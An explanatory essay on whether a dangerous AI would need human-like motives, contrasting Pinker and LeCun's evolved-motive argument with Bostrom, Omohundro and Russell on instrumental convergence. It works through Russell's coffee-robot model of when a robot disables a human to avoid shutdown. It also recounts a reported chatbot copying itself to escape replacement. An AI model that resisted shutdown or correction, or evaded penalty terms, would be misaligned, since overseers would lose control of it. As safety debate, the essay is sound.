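# Would a hostile AI need human-like motives? The argument from evolution and the analogy with insects

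## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could endanger humanity without human-like hostility. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others, doubt that machines would turn on people of their own accord. Their evolved-motive argument holds that aggression and the urge to rule come from evolution, which did not shape machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that hostility isn't necessary, because a capable machine with almost any goal could do great harm to people without feeling anything toward them.

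The dispute is narrower than the general debate about the dangers of AI. Hardly anyone on either side denies that people can use AI systems as weapons or to spread false information. The two sides disagree about harm that no human intended. The question is whether an AI system that hurt people on a large scale, without being told to, would have to want the things that a hostile human wants.

### Four routes to harm

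"Hostile" can mean several things, and people in this debate often switch meanings partway through an argument. At least four routes to harm need to be distinguished.

Malevolence is wanting others to come to harm, whether for its own sake or out of hatred, spite or a wish to dominate. An AI that resented years of unpaid work and took revenge would be malevolent. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they reject the revenge story. In "Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism", a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they object that a machine can be highly intelligent without any of the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness.

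A drive to dominate counts as malevolence under this definition, but it needs its own entry because someone can crave rule over others without wishing them pain. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It concerns language models, which developers train first to predict human text and then, usually, to act as assistants. Such a model can pick up a persona, a character whose traits it reproduces, from its training text. Amodei thinks one of these personas might simply be power-hungry, in the way that some people like the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than anything they could gain from the role.

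An AI has instrumental reasons to harm people when doing so helps it reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It has no grudge against people and no desire to rule them. But if it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would immediately stop cooperating.

Indifference means giving no weight to another's welfare, so that any harm is a side effect. Stephen Hawking's example was an anthill in the way of a dam. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that humans wiped out the woolly mammoth and the moa, and now threaten gorillas and rhinos, more or less as a byproduct of pursuing other things.

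Instrumental reasons and indifference are easy to confuse because neither involves ill will. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the people moved out of the way. A machine that only needed their land would then leave them alone, but one that predicted they might switch it off would still have reason to pursue them. In practice the two may well occur together, because an agent that cared about people might drop a plan that would kill them. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which Aaronson quotes in his review, is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Here the usefulness of the atoms is the instrumental reason, and the AI has no opposing reason because it does not love you.

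These four do not cover everything. Amodei also worries about a model that takes moral ideas to an extreme and concludes that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or one that decides it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. A machine that killed out of moral conviction would not be indifferent, and it might not be malevolent in any ordinary sense.

Fiction makes the routes even harder to tell apart. Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, is the standard image of a machine that hates people, but Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* describes Skynet's war on humanity as a pre-emptive strike to keep humans from shutting it down. Self-defence is compatible with several motives, so a viewer would have to know whether Skynet valued survival for its own sake or needed to survive in order to do something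 else.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and survival

Philosophers mark that difference by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's later book, says that the book never seems to define final goals. The commentary describes them as the goals to which an agent tailors everything else it does.

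Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote about instrumental goals before Bostrom, called them "basic AI drives". Bostrom found the word "drives" misleading. It suggests an urge like hunger, but an instrumental goal requires only working out which actions lead to which results. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file taxes.

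Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Bostrom observes that humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it and still try to stay in operation because it could not otherwise finish its work.

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned that it faced replacement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked him whether he really thought that an AI had a survival instinct, he said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals people gave it. His remark in the lecture attributes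 a human-like wish to the machine, while his later answer treats survival as a means to those goals.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom the magazine also consulted, thinks that an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and break down unless the system maintains them. Such a system would care first about existing and second about its assigned tasks. The magazine's essay presents this as a refutation of Hinton. It may refute the London remark, but it does not obviously refute the claim that a machine could protect itself as a means to an end, since that claim does not require the machine to care about existing in Di Paolo's sense.

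### Two theses about intelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom's account of what it would want begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. There are some exceptions: a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

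Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or good sense about what to want. He illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. Bostrom thinks the thesis could still be true if objective moral truths were discovered, because an agent might be excellent at getting what it wants and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths.

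The orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of AI are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, which starts from the claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist in our universe.

Both sides use this idea. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal, so a very clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson from nearly the same premise. If intelligence brings no ambition, it brings no benevolence either, and nobody can count on a superintelligence to come to care about others merely by becoming wise. They disagree about who chooses the goal. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals "we set for it", which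 assumes that people will succeed in setting them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that his thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

Pinker accepts only half of the thesis. In a 2018 interview with Quillette, from which ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage, he called it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power. But he also said that a system that made paperclips while oblivious to every other goal, such as leaving human beings alone, would be "artificially stupid". Bostrom would call the same machine intelligent if it was good enough at making paperclips, so they partly disagree about what the word "intelligent" means. The rest of their disagreement is about engineering, because Pinker also thinks that no technologically sophisticated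 society would invent such a machine and put it in charge.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Cruelty and love of power are not on the list, but someone who saw only the behaviour of an agent pursuing all of these goals could easily mistake its instrumental reasons for a drive to dominate.

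Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It can exist even when the system understands what they want. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a system good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, and they worry that it would not care. They reject the picture of a machine that carries on with its task like a runaway lawn mower, never realizing that people would have preferred something else.

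### The charge of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human traits to things that do not have them. Bostrom gives the examples of people saying that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate, or that a car did not want to start. A more instructive example, from Yudkowsky, is the old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that any creature would, without asking what a giant insect might desire.

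Those who doubt the danger accuse those who worry about it of the same mistake. Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", giving a machine the ambitions of a male primate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that language makes the error tempting. Because chatbots talk, people imagine that they are anxious to avoid being switched off before they finish a task, but nobody imagines this of Sora, a program that generates videos.

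The worried make a version of the same charge against anyone who argues that AI is safe because it has no human motives. They say this argument assumes that only human motives could lead to harm. If Anyone Builds It makes the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and no desire to prove itself the best. A promising young player who lost both would stop playing well, but Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which required neither. The example shows that a machine can pursue a goal very effectively without the feelings that drive a person towards it. Deep Blue's engineers chose its goal, though, so the example doesn't show that a machine would come to pursue a harmful one.

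The two accusations are less opposed than they sound. Bostrom agrees with the sceptics about evolution and takes their point further than their argument requires. He would expect an intelligent alien to be more like us than an AI is, because the alien would have evolved too, and might well care about food, predators, offspring and perhaps its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, "not even to the slightest degree". Both sides therefore reject the idea of a vengeful robot, but they disagree about whether an AI without human-like motives could still be dangerous.

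Language models make the charge harder to apply in either direction. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers have found these models to be far more psychologically complex than a machine with one narrow goal, and that the models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they are trained on. If he is right, describing such a model in human terms is sometimes accurate, and its lack of an evolutionary past does not settle what motives it has.

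### What depends on the answer

If large-scale harm requires malevolence or a drive to dominate, builders can prevent it by leaving those motives out, and few would have reason to put them in. Amodei, who does not share this position, illustrates it by saying that nobody fears a Roomba robot vacuum will go on a murderous rampage, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from.

If instrumental reasons and indifference are enough to make an AI hostile, leaving out human-like motives will not make it safe. A machine is already indifferent to people if nobody has given it any concern for them. Its makers would have to give it that concern, make it accept correction, or limit what it can do. A long record of good behaviour would not prove that they had succeeded, because a machine may cooperate only while doing so serves its goal. Bostrom warns that such cooperation ends when circumstances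 no longer make it useful to the machine.

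## The argument that AI lacks the motives evolution gave us

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the evolved-motive argument briefly in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a September 2019 essay in *Scientific American*. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. They write that stories of power-hungry robots puzzle a neuroscientist, and they argue that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world.

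### The argument in four steps

The essay in Scientific American is informal, but its reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal.
2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection built those wants into their nervous systems.
3. Natural selection did not build AI systems.
4. Therefore an AI will want to survive or to dominate only if someone gives it that want.

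Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is like horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They say people associate intelligence with ambition because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual gain rank and leave offspring. This association would explain the appeal of takeover stories, though that appeal doesn't make the stories false.

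The essay links survival to dominance. Its subtitle, which an editor may have written, refers to "the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others". If self-preservation leads to dominance, then a machine that protected itself for some reason other than instinct might also come to seek dominance. Zador and LeCun don't pursue this, because they think a machine has no survival instinct.

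### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

The essay's evidence comes mostly from animals. Zador and LeCun suggest that if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans, both highly intelligent, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of conquest. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in close-knit groups with no clear hierarchy and no ruling matriarch. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. Females do not seek dominance, and males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

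The essay cites no studies for these descriptions. If they are accurate, the female elephants refute the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate, since one intelligent animal without that drive is enough. The contrast between the sexes also supports the argument, because male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting.

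The claim about testosterone is weaker. Two species are too few to establish a correlation, and the essay itself attributes fighting among male elephants to competition for mates. Testosterone may prepare a male to fight, but fighting is useful to him because he has rivals. An AI has no hormones, but it could still compete with people for scarce resources such as electricity or computer chips.

No animal could provide evidence on the other half of the argument, that an intelligent system might lack a survival instinct, because animals all have one. The elephant and orangutan examples also concern rank within a species, while the fear about AI concerns the power of one kind of being over another. Humans largely decide how much forest orangutans keep, and they didn't get that power by having more testosterone. Harm doesn't require a wish for rank either, since a herd of female elephants with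 no hierarchy can still flatten a farmer's crop.

### Earlier versions by McCarthy and Pinker

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had stated part of the argument forty years earlier in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), a memo about when it makes sense to credit machines with beliefs. He held that intelligent behaviour does not require human-like motives such as love and hate, though he thought programmers could probably make computers exhibit them. In an endnote, he added that the problems humans face largely determine how they think, so a Martian or a machine with similar problems would need similar ways of thinking. Human motives, by contrast, seemed to him to have many "accidental features" that Martians might lack and that programmers would not be inclined to copy. He said the memo was not the place to argue for this view.

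He treats Martians and machines alike, but Bostrom's point that aliens would also have evolved counts against this. McCarthy's point about machines rests on what programmers would choose to write, which was a reasonable guide when people specified a program's behaviour by hand. Developers do not write a language model's motives by hand.

McCarthy returned to the subject in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), where he expected robots to need many features of human consciousness, but not all. One section is headed "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions". By then he was advising designers, and his advice would be pointless if robots could never have human-like emotions.

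Steven Pinker made a much fuller case in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He starts from the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which require a robot, in order of priority, not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself. Pinker thinks Asimov was right to give self-protection its own law, because it does not emerge automatically in a complex system. A robot that destroys itself is just as easy to build, he argues, and many of the most intelligent machines of the time were cruise missiles and smart bombs. The other two laws puzzle him. He asks why a robot would need an order not to do harm when its makers could simply never order it to do harm. Malevolence, he writes, "does not come free with computation but has to be programmed in".

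The missiles support his point that a fairly clever machine can place no value on its own survival. But they don't fully support him, because a missile still kills people, and one that could dodge defensive fire would have reason to do so until it reached its target.

Earlier in the same chapter, Pinker retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that answers his question about harm. A robot has to fetch a spare battery from a room, but the battery is on a wagon with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. Nobody had ordered the robot to do any damage. It fails because it lacks foresight, and Pinker might say that a cleverer robot would see the explosion coming, but that robot would still need a reason to avoid it.

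He also doubts that computers could organize a revolt, since each would have to risk "early martyrdom" and might leave the danger to others. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because a machine that did not care about surviving would not fear martyrdom. His most important concession is that the kinder motives are a challenging engineering problem too, just as he had said of aggression.

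By 2015 fears about AI had returned, and Edge asked its contributors about thinking machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) traced the behavior of despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive brain circuits that natural selection had shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that many prophets of doom never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule the world.

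If two sexes of one species can differ in what they want, a machine need not want what an ambitious man wants. But the comparison assumes more than an absence of ambition. Women who have no wish to kill innocent people generally also care about them, and that concern has an evolutionary history too. Lacking male aggression would not give a machine that concern.

### Ambition learned from other people

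The evolved-motive argument also has a cultural version, which needs separate treatment. Humans acquire ambition, a sense of honour and a taste for conquest partly from their parents, their peers and the stories they hear. On this version, a machine will not have these motives either, because it has no upbringing and no reputation to defend.

Zador and LeCun don't make this argument, and it doesn't follow from the fact that AI did not evolve biologically. Instincts pass from parent to child through genes, but culture spreads by imitation, teaching and writing, and a system without genes can still learn from writing. Whether a machine could acquire human motives this way depends on what it learned from. Pinker's example in 1997 of software that would never turn to crime was WordPerfect, a word processor that had not learned from people. Language models do learn from human writing, a good deal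 of which is about ambition and revenge, and only experiments can show whether they also acquire some of those motives.

In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues that differences in norms and institutions explain nearly all the variation in freedom of thought between societies and periods, which makes it harder to set culture aside. Europeans burned heretics when the latest technology was quill and ink, while today's rich democracies could put a camera in every bedroom but have not. The rulers in all these places presumably had much the same primate brains, so how far they went in crushing dissent depended heavily on ideas, which Pinker describes as patterns of information distributed across brains.

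He concludes, reassuringly, that a society with good institutions can tame its technology. But if patterns of information can make people more or less domineering, one would have to know which patterns a machine had absorbed, not just that it has no primate brain circuits.

In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015) answers the same Edge question with the opposite prediction, that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power". His precedents are governments, corporations and charities, which he calls ambitious, semi-autonomous constructions that people designed to serve them. A corporation has no genes or testosterone, yet it can go on expanding long after its founders have died, which suggests that ambitious behaviour is not limited to animals. But the people who make a corporation's decisions have human instincts and upbringing, so the example cannot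 show that ambition would arise in a machine that runs without people. Hillis also writes that it is in the nature of intelligence to grow. Zador and LeCun's argument is strongest against this claim, because an ability to reach goals does not by itself include a goal of growing.

### The missing premise

The argument is sound if its conclusion is only that an AI will not inherit motives in the way that animals do. Zador and LeCun draw the stronger conclusion that an AI will lack a drive to survive or dominate unless someone builds it in. This does not follow, because a trait that came from natural selection in animals can also have other sources. Their own list of adaptations includes the ability to fly, which aeroplanes have, and intelligence, which Zador and LeCun expect machines to have.

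They could fairly reply that engineers worked hard to make machines fly and are working hard to make them think, but nobody is trying to build a machine that wants to dominate. To conclude that AI is safe, however, they must also assume that neither this drive nor anything else that would do the same damage can arise in a machine unintentionally.

That premise could be false in several ways. A machine might protect itself because it could not otherwise complete its task, an objection that the computer scientist Stuart Russell put to LeCun in 2019. It might learn motives from text, or selection of some kind might act on AI systems. Its makers might also train it toward a goal slightly different from the one they meant. The Scientific American essay does not rule out any of these. It allows for "unknown unknowns" among the risks of AI, but ranks even those above an accidental takeover.

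Pinker writes in a 2019 essay that in humans, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", because natural selection is a competitive process. Bostrom can accept this about dominating rivals, but he lists acquiring resources as an instrumental goal. If the desire for resources is only an evolved appetite, as Pinker implies, a machine won't have it unless someone installs it. But if resources are useful for almost any purpose, a machine could come to seek them through planning, without the instinct humans have. The history of primates can't show which view is right, because humans have the appetite and can also see that resources are useful.

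Pinker's reasons for thinking that unintended sources of harm won't matter much come from engineering, not evolution. He separates the fear of a machine that pursues its assigned goal regardless of side effects from the fear of a machine with a will to power. He answers the first much as he did in Quillette, arguing that nobody competent would put such a machine in charge and that a clever one would not blunder so badly. He adds that even an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of much of the physical world.

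These are predictions about how careful people will be and how quickly AI will improve. They may be correct, but the fact that AI did not evolve doesn't support them. Defenders of the argument also disagree about the speed of progress. In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and relied on having plenty of time to correct mistakes. *Steering the future of AI*, a conference report from Digital Watch, reports that LeCun expects human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably not through today's language models.

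### Maternal instincts and guardrails

Evolution gave humans pity, affection and care for their children as well as aggression. A machine that lacks the dangerous motives because it did not evolve would also lack the protective ones. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI needs to be given one of these protective motives, something like a maternal instinct toward people.

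Fortune (2025) reports that Hinton thinks it is only a matter of time before AI becomes power-hungry enough to threaten people. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also argued that keeping machines permanently subservient won't work. He wants people to relate to a superintelligence as a child does to its mother, because the child is his example of a less intelligent being who guides a more intelligent one. Crest Africa quotes him as saying that intelligence is "just one part of a being" and that AI also needs empathy toward us. He has kept to this view. TechCentral.ie (2026), which mentions a Canadian radio segment from February 2026, says he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because nobody can fire their mother.

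LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own long-standing idea, which he calls objective-driven AI. The architecture of such a system permits only actions that serve the objectives people have given it, within certain guardrails. The two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder reports that many simpler rules go with them, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun describes all of these as the machine equivalent of instincts. He points out that, as a side effect of the parental instinct, humans and many other species sometimes protect or befriend helpless or cute animals of another species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

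In their 2019 essay, LeCun and Zador reassured readers that AI lacks the dangerous instincts. In his reply to Hinton, LeCun instead proposes giving it protective ones. The two positions are compatible, and the essay approvingly mentions Asimov's law against harming people. But if lacking evolved motives were enough to make a machine safe, it would not need an instinct against running people over.

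Hinton and LeCun still disagree about obedience. LeCun makes submission one of his two main guardrails, while Hinton expects it to fail with a more intelligent machine. Submission might also conflict with empathy. A mother who cares about her three-year-old overrules him several times a day, so a machine with both drives would need a way to decide which prevails. LeCun's example of affection between species raises another difficulty, because that affection is uneven, and many people who dote on kittens eat pigs. A designer who copied the parental instinct would have to make sure that it covered all people, whether or not they seemed helpless or sweet.

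LeCun remains confident that humans will stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which is mainly about AI in science, he predicts that AI systems will work like a staff of diligent research assistants. Some may be better than the scientists at solving individual problems, but "we will still be their boss". In earlier tweets quoted by Futurism, he asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves, when political, business and military leaders already have staff who are smarter than they are. In another post, as The Decoder summarizes it, he argued that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

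All of this is true of companies, but it is weak evidence about machines. A director can manage cleverer people partly because they want to keep their salaries and reputations, and most of them would feel bad about ruining the director even if they could get away with it. LeCun's own account of where motives come from implies that a machine would have none of these motives unless someone built them in.

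LeCun's guardrails would have to take the place of those motives, but they are meant for systems that do not yet exist in the form he wants, and he does not claim that today's language models have them. In the interview, he and Manyika discuss how developers fine-tune language models on common questions. LeCun says there are always many less common questions that a model has not been trained on, and it may respond to these with nonsense. He would prefer a system with a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. A person would specify the outcome they want, and the system would search for a sequence of actions to achieve it.

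Such a search could arrive at the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. The guardrails would then have to exclude every harmful plan the search might otherwise select, including plans nobody had thought of. Digital Watch reports that LeCun compares the task to making air travel safe through careful engineering and regulation. Aviation is an encouraging precedent in many ways, but an airliner does not devise its own plans for reaching a goal, so its designers never had to anticipate them.

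## The robot that must fetch the coffee

A well-known reply to the evolved-motive argument describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot has no survival instinct and no wish to rule anyone, but it still has a reason to disable a person who might switch it off. Stuart Russell put this example to Yann LeCun in 2019, but the reasoning began earlier, with the example of a chess-playing robot.

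### A chess robot without instincts

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. At the conference where he presented the paper, the roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro told the audience in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even chess robots could do harm.

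The argument covers any machine that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its design. Suppose a robot's goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro explains that such a robot would kill because nothing in its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, gives murder a negative weight.

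The robot also has a reason to keep its goal. If an engineer wants it to play checkers as well, the robot judges the plan by its current goal, and dividing its time would mean playing less chess. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into other computers and rob banks. Omohundro says it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He is describing its behavior, since the robot has none of the feelings that make a person paranoid.

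Omohundro allows a few exceptions to the rule that machines keep their goals, and one of them bears on hostility. A machine in conflict with others might gain by adopting a goal of retribution, which would make it punish an attacker even when it would lose by doing so, and by letting the others see that it had adopted this goal. They would then believe its threats and might leave it alone. The machine would have adopted the goal by calculation, but it would now want something very like revenge for its own sake. A machine could therefore, at least in principle, become malevolent for an instrumental reason.

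People have told Omohundro that his reasoning "only applies to evolved systems". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, and lists committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. These examples do little to answer the objection, because hives and bacteria evolved, and committees and companies consist of people, who also evolved. But his argument doesn't depend on the examples, because the chess robot can't play once it is unplugged, whether or not it evolved.

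Omohundro limited his claim from the start in ways that summaries often leave out. He defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he accepted that they would not apply to a machine whose goal was to turn itself off. He also assumed that a capable machine that can redesign itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences until it acted on a single utility function. Otherwise, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off by its own standards. Bostrom is less sure that machines would do this, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may gain little by removing them.

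### What Bostrom added

Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument assumes that the agent has a goal that "extends some way into the future", because only then can the agent advance that goal by continuing to exist.

He thinks that keeping the goal is more basic than survival. Humans tend to put survival first because it is usually one of our final goals. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy if the remaining copies pursue the same goal. It might therefore not resist being shut down on one machine, but it would resist an attempt to rewrite the goal in every copy.

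Bostrom's account of resources is also an answer to Steven Pinker, who attributes the desire to amass them to natural selection. Bostrom agrees that people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and finding a mate. But he says we can't infer that a machine with no social life would stop once it had enough to run on, because extra matter and energy could give it faster computation, backup systems and stronger defences. He allows that a machine might not seek more resources if they were hard to acquire, or if rivals of similar power had already claimed them.

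### Russell's example in numbers

The public argument began when LeCun posted on Facebook the *Scientific American* essay he wrote with Anthony Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful. He complained that LeCun had never addressed this point.

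Russell replied that the point could not be addressed, because it was "a simple mathematical observation". He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice with states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards. In his model, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot would necessarily press the button, even though it had no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

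He gave no figures, but the example becomes clearer with some. Let V be the value of the coffee to the robot and p the chance that the human switches it off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the human, it removes that risk but may face three costs. Its designers may have set a penalty, h, for disabling someone. Other people may retaliate, with a chance r of stopping the robot. Pressing the button also takes one step of time, and g is the fraction of the coffee's value that remains after the delay. The robot disables the human if

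g(1 − r)V − h > (1 − p)V

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 (V = 1), the chance of being switched off is one per cent (p = 0.01), and disabling the human has none of the three drawbacks (g = 1, h = 0, r = 0). Disabling the human is then worth 1 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, so the robot presses the button. As long as pressing it has no drawbacks, any value of p above zero gives the same result, so Russell was right to say "however small".

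### LeCun's safeguards

One of LeCun's five points in reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and anyone can turn it off. This is correct in Russell's model, because after delivery the robot has nothing left to gain by disabling anyone. But the robot compares 1 with 0.99 before delivery, so it has already pressed the button by the time the coffee arrives.

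Many goals also lack such a clear end. The Next Web (2019) described the coffee robot as essentially Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine that goes on to turn the whole world into a paperclip factory. But the robot's job is done once it has fetched one cup of coffee, whereas the maximizer never finishes, however many paperclips it makes. Olds's stock trader also has a goal with no end.

Bostrom argues in a footnote that a machine with a limited goal may keep working after reaching it. A machine that had to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, if it had nothing better to do. The coffee robot might likewise be only 99.9 per cent sure that it had brought the right drink. A thousandth of the coffee's value would then still be at stake, and with a one per cent chance of shutdown the robot would gain 0.00001 by disabling the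 human. Without a penalty, this gain would be enough reason to do so. A penalty of 0.02 is two thousand times larger than the gain, so LeCun's point holds up well for a finite task with some safeguard.

He thought safeguards were the obvious remedy anyway. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that count against harmful behaviour. The penalty h in the formula is such a term. With h = 0.02 and the other values as before, disabling the human is worth 0.98 and leaving the human alone is still worth 0.99, so the robot now leaves the human alone. Its choice in both cases follows from comparing these values, and requires neither an instinct to attack nor compassion.

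But if the coffee is worth 100 and the penalty stays at 0.02, disabling the human is worth 99.98 and leaving the human alone is worth 99, so the robot presses the button again. With no delay or retaliation, the penalty has to exceed p times V to deter the robot, which here is 1. The penalty also has to be larger if the human is more likely to switch the robot off. If V is 1 but the human is walking towards the switch, so that p is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.5.

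A penalty of, say, a million would stop the robot from pressing the button for any ordinary coffee. But if the penalty also applied to accidents, a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone with hot water would cancel the value of a coffee worth 1, and the robot would stay where it was. A useful robot has to accept small risks to people while refusing to harm them deliberately, and that is harder to specify than a large penalty.

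A penalty also works only on the actions it covers. If the designers penalised the button but forgot about the kitchen door, the robot could lock the human out and collect the full value of the coffee. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi was more hopeful, though she granted that giving machines human values was still a research challenge. She thought the robot should have guidelines and priorities, so that it could understand that coffee is not worth a human life, and she asked why anyone would build a machine without them.

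LeCun did not expect designers to foresee everything. He said they would be "rather incompetent" if they had no way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. Omohundro's point about checkers raises a problem for this approach. Suppose that engineers want to add a penalty to the robot that has none. After the change it will leave the human alone, so its chance of delivering the coffee will fall from 1 to 0.99. Judged by its present goal, accepting the correction is as bad as accepting the risk of shutdown was.

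LeCun answers that machines are easier to correct than people. Laws and education can only give a person outside reasons to behave, but an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly. He is right about any machine that cannot prevent the rewriting. Omohundro was thinking of machines capable enough to treat a barrier as a problem to solve, so they disagree mainly about how much control engineers would keep over such machines.

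### Zador's point about retaliation

Zador objected to the claim that disabling the human was the best solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he wrote, killing people is risky because others will retaliate, perhaps with robots designed to protect humans. LeCun argued that even the most intelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He added that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win if it had similar computing resources.

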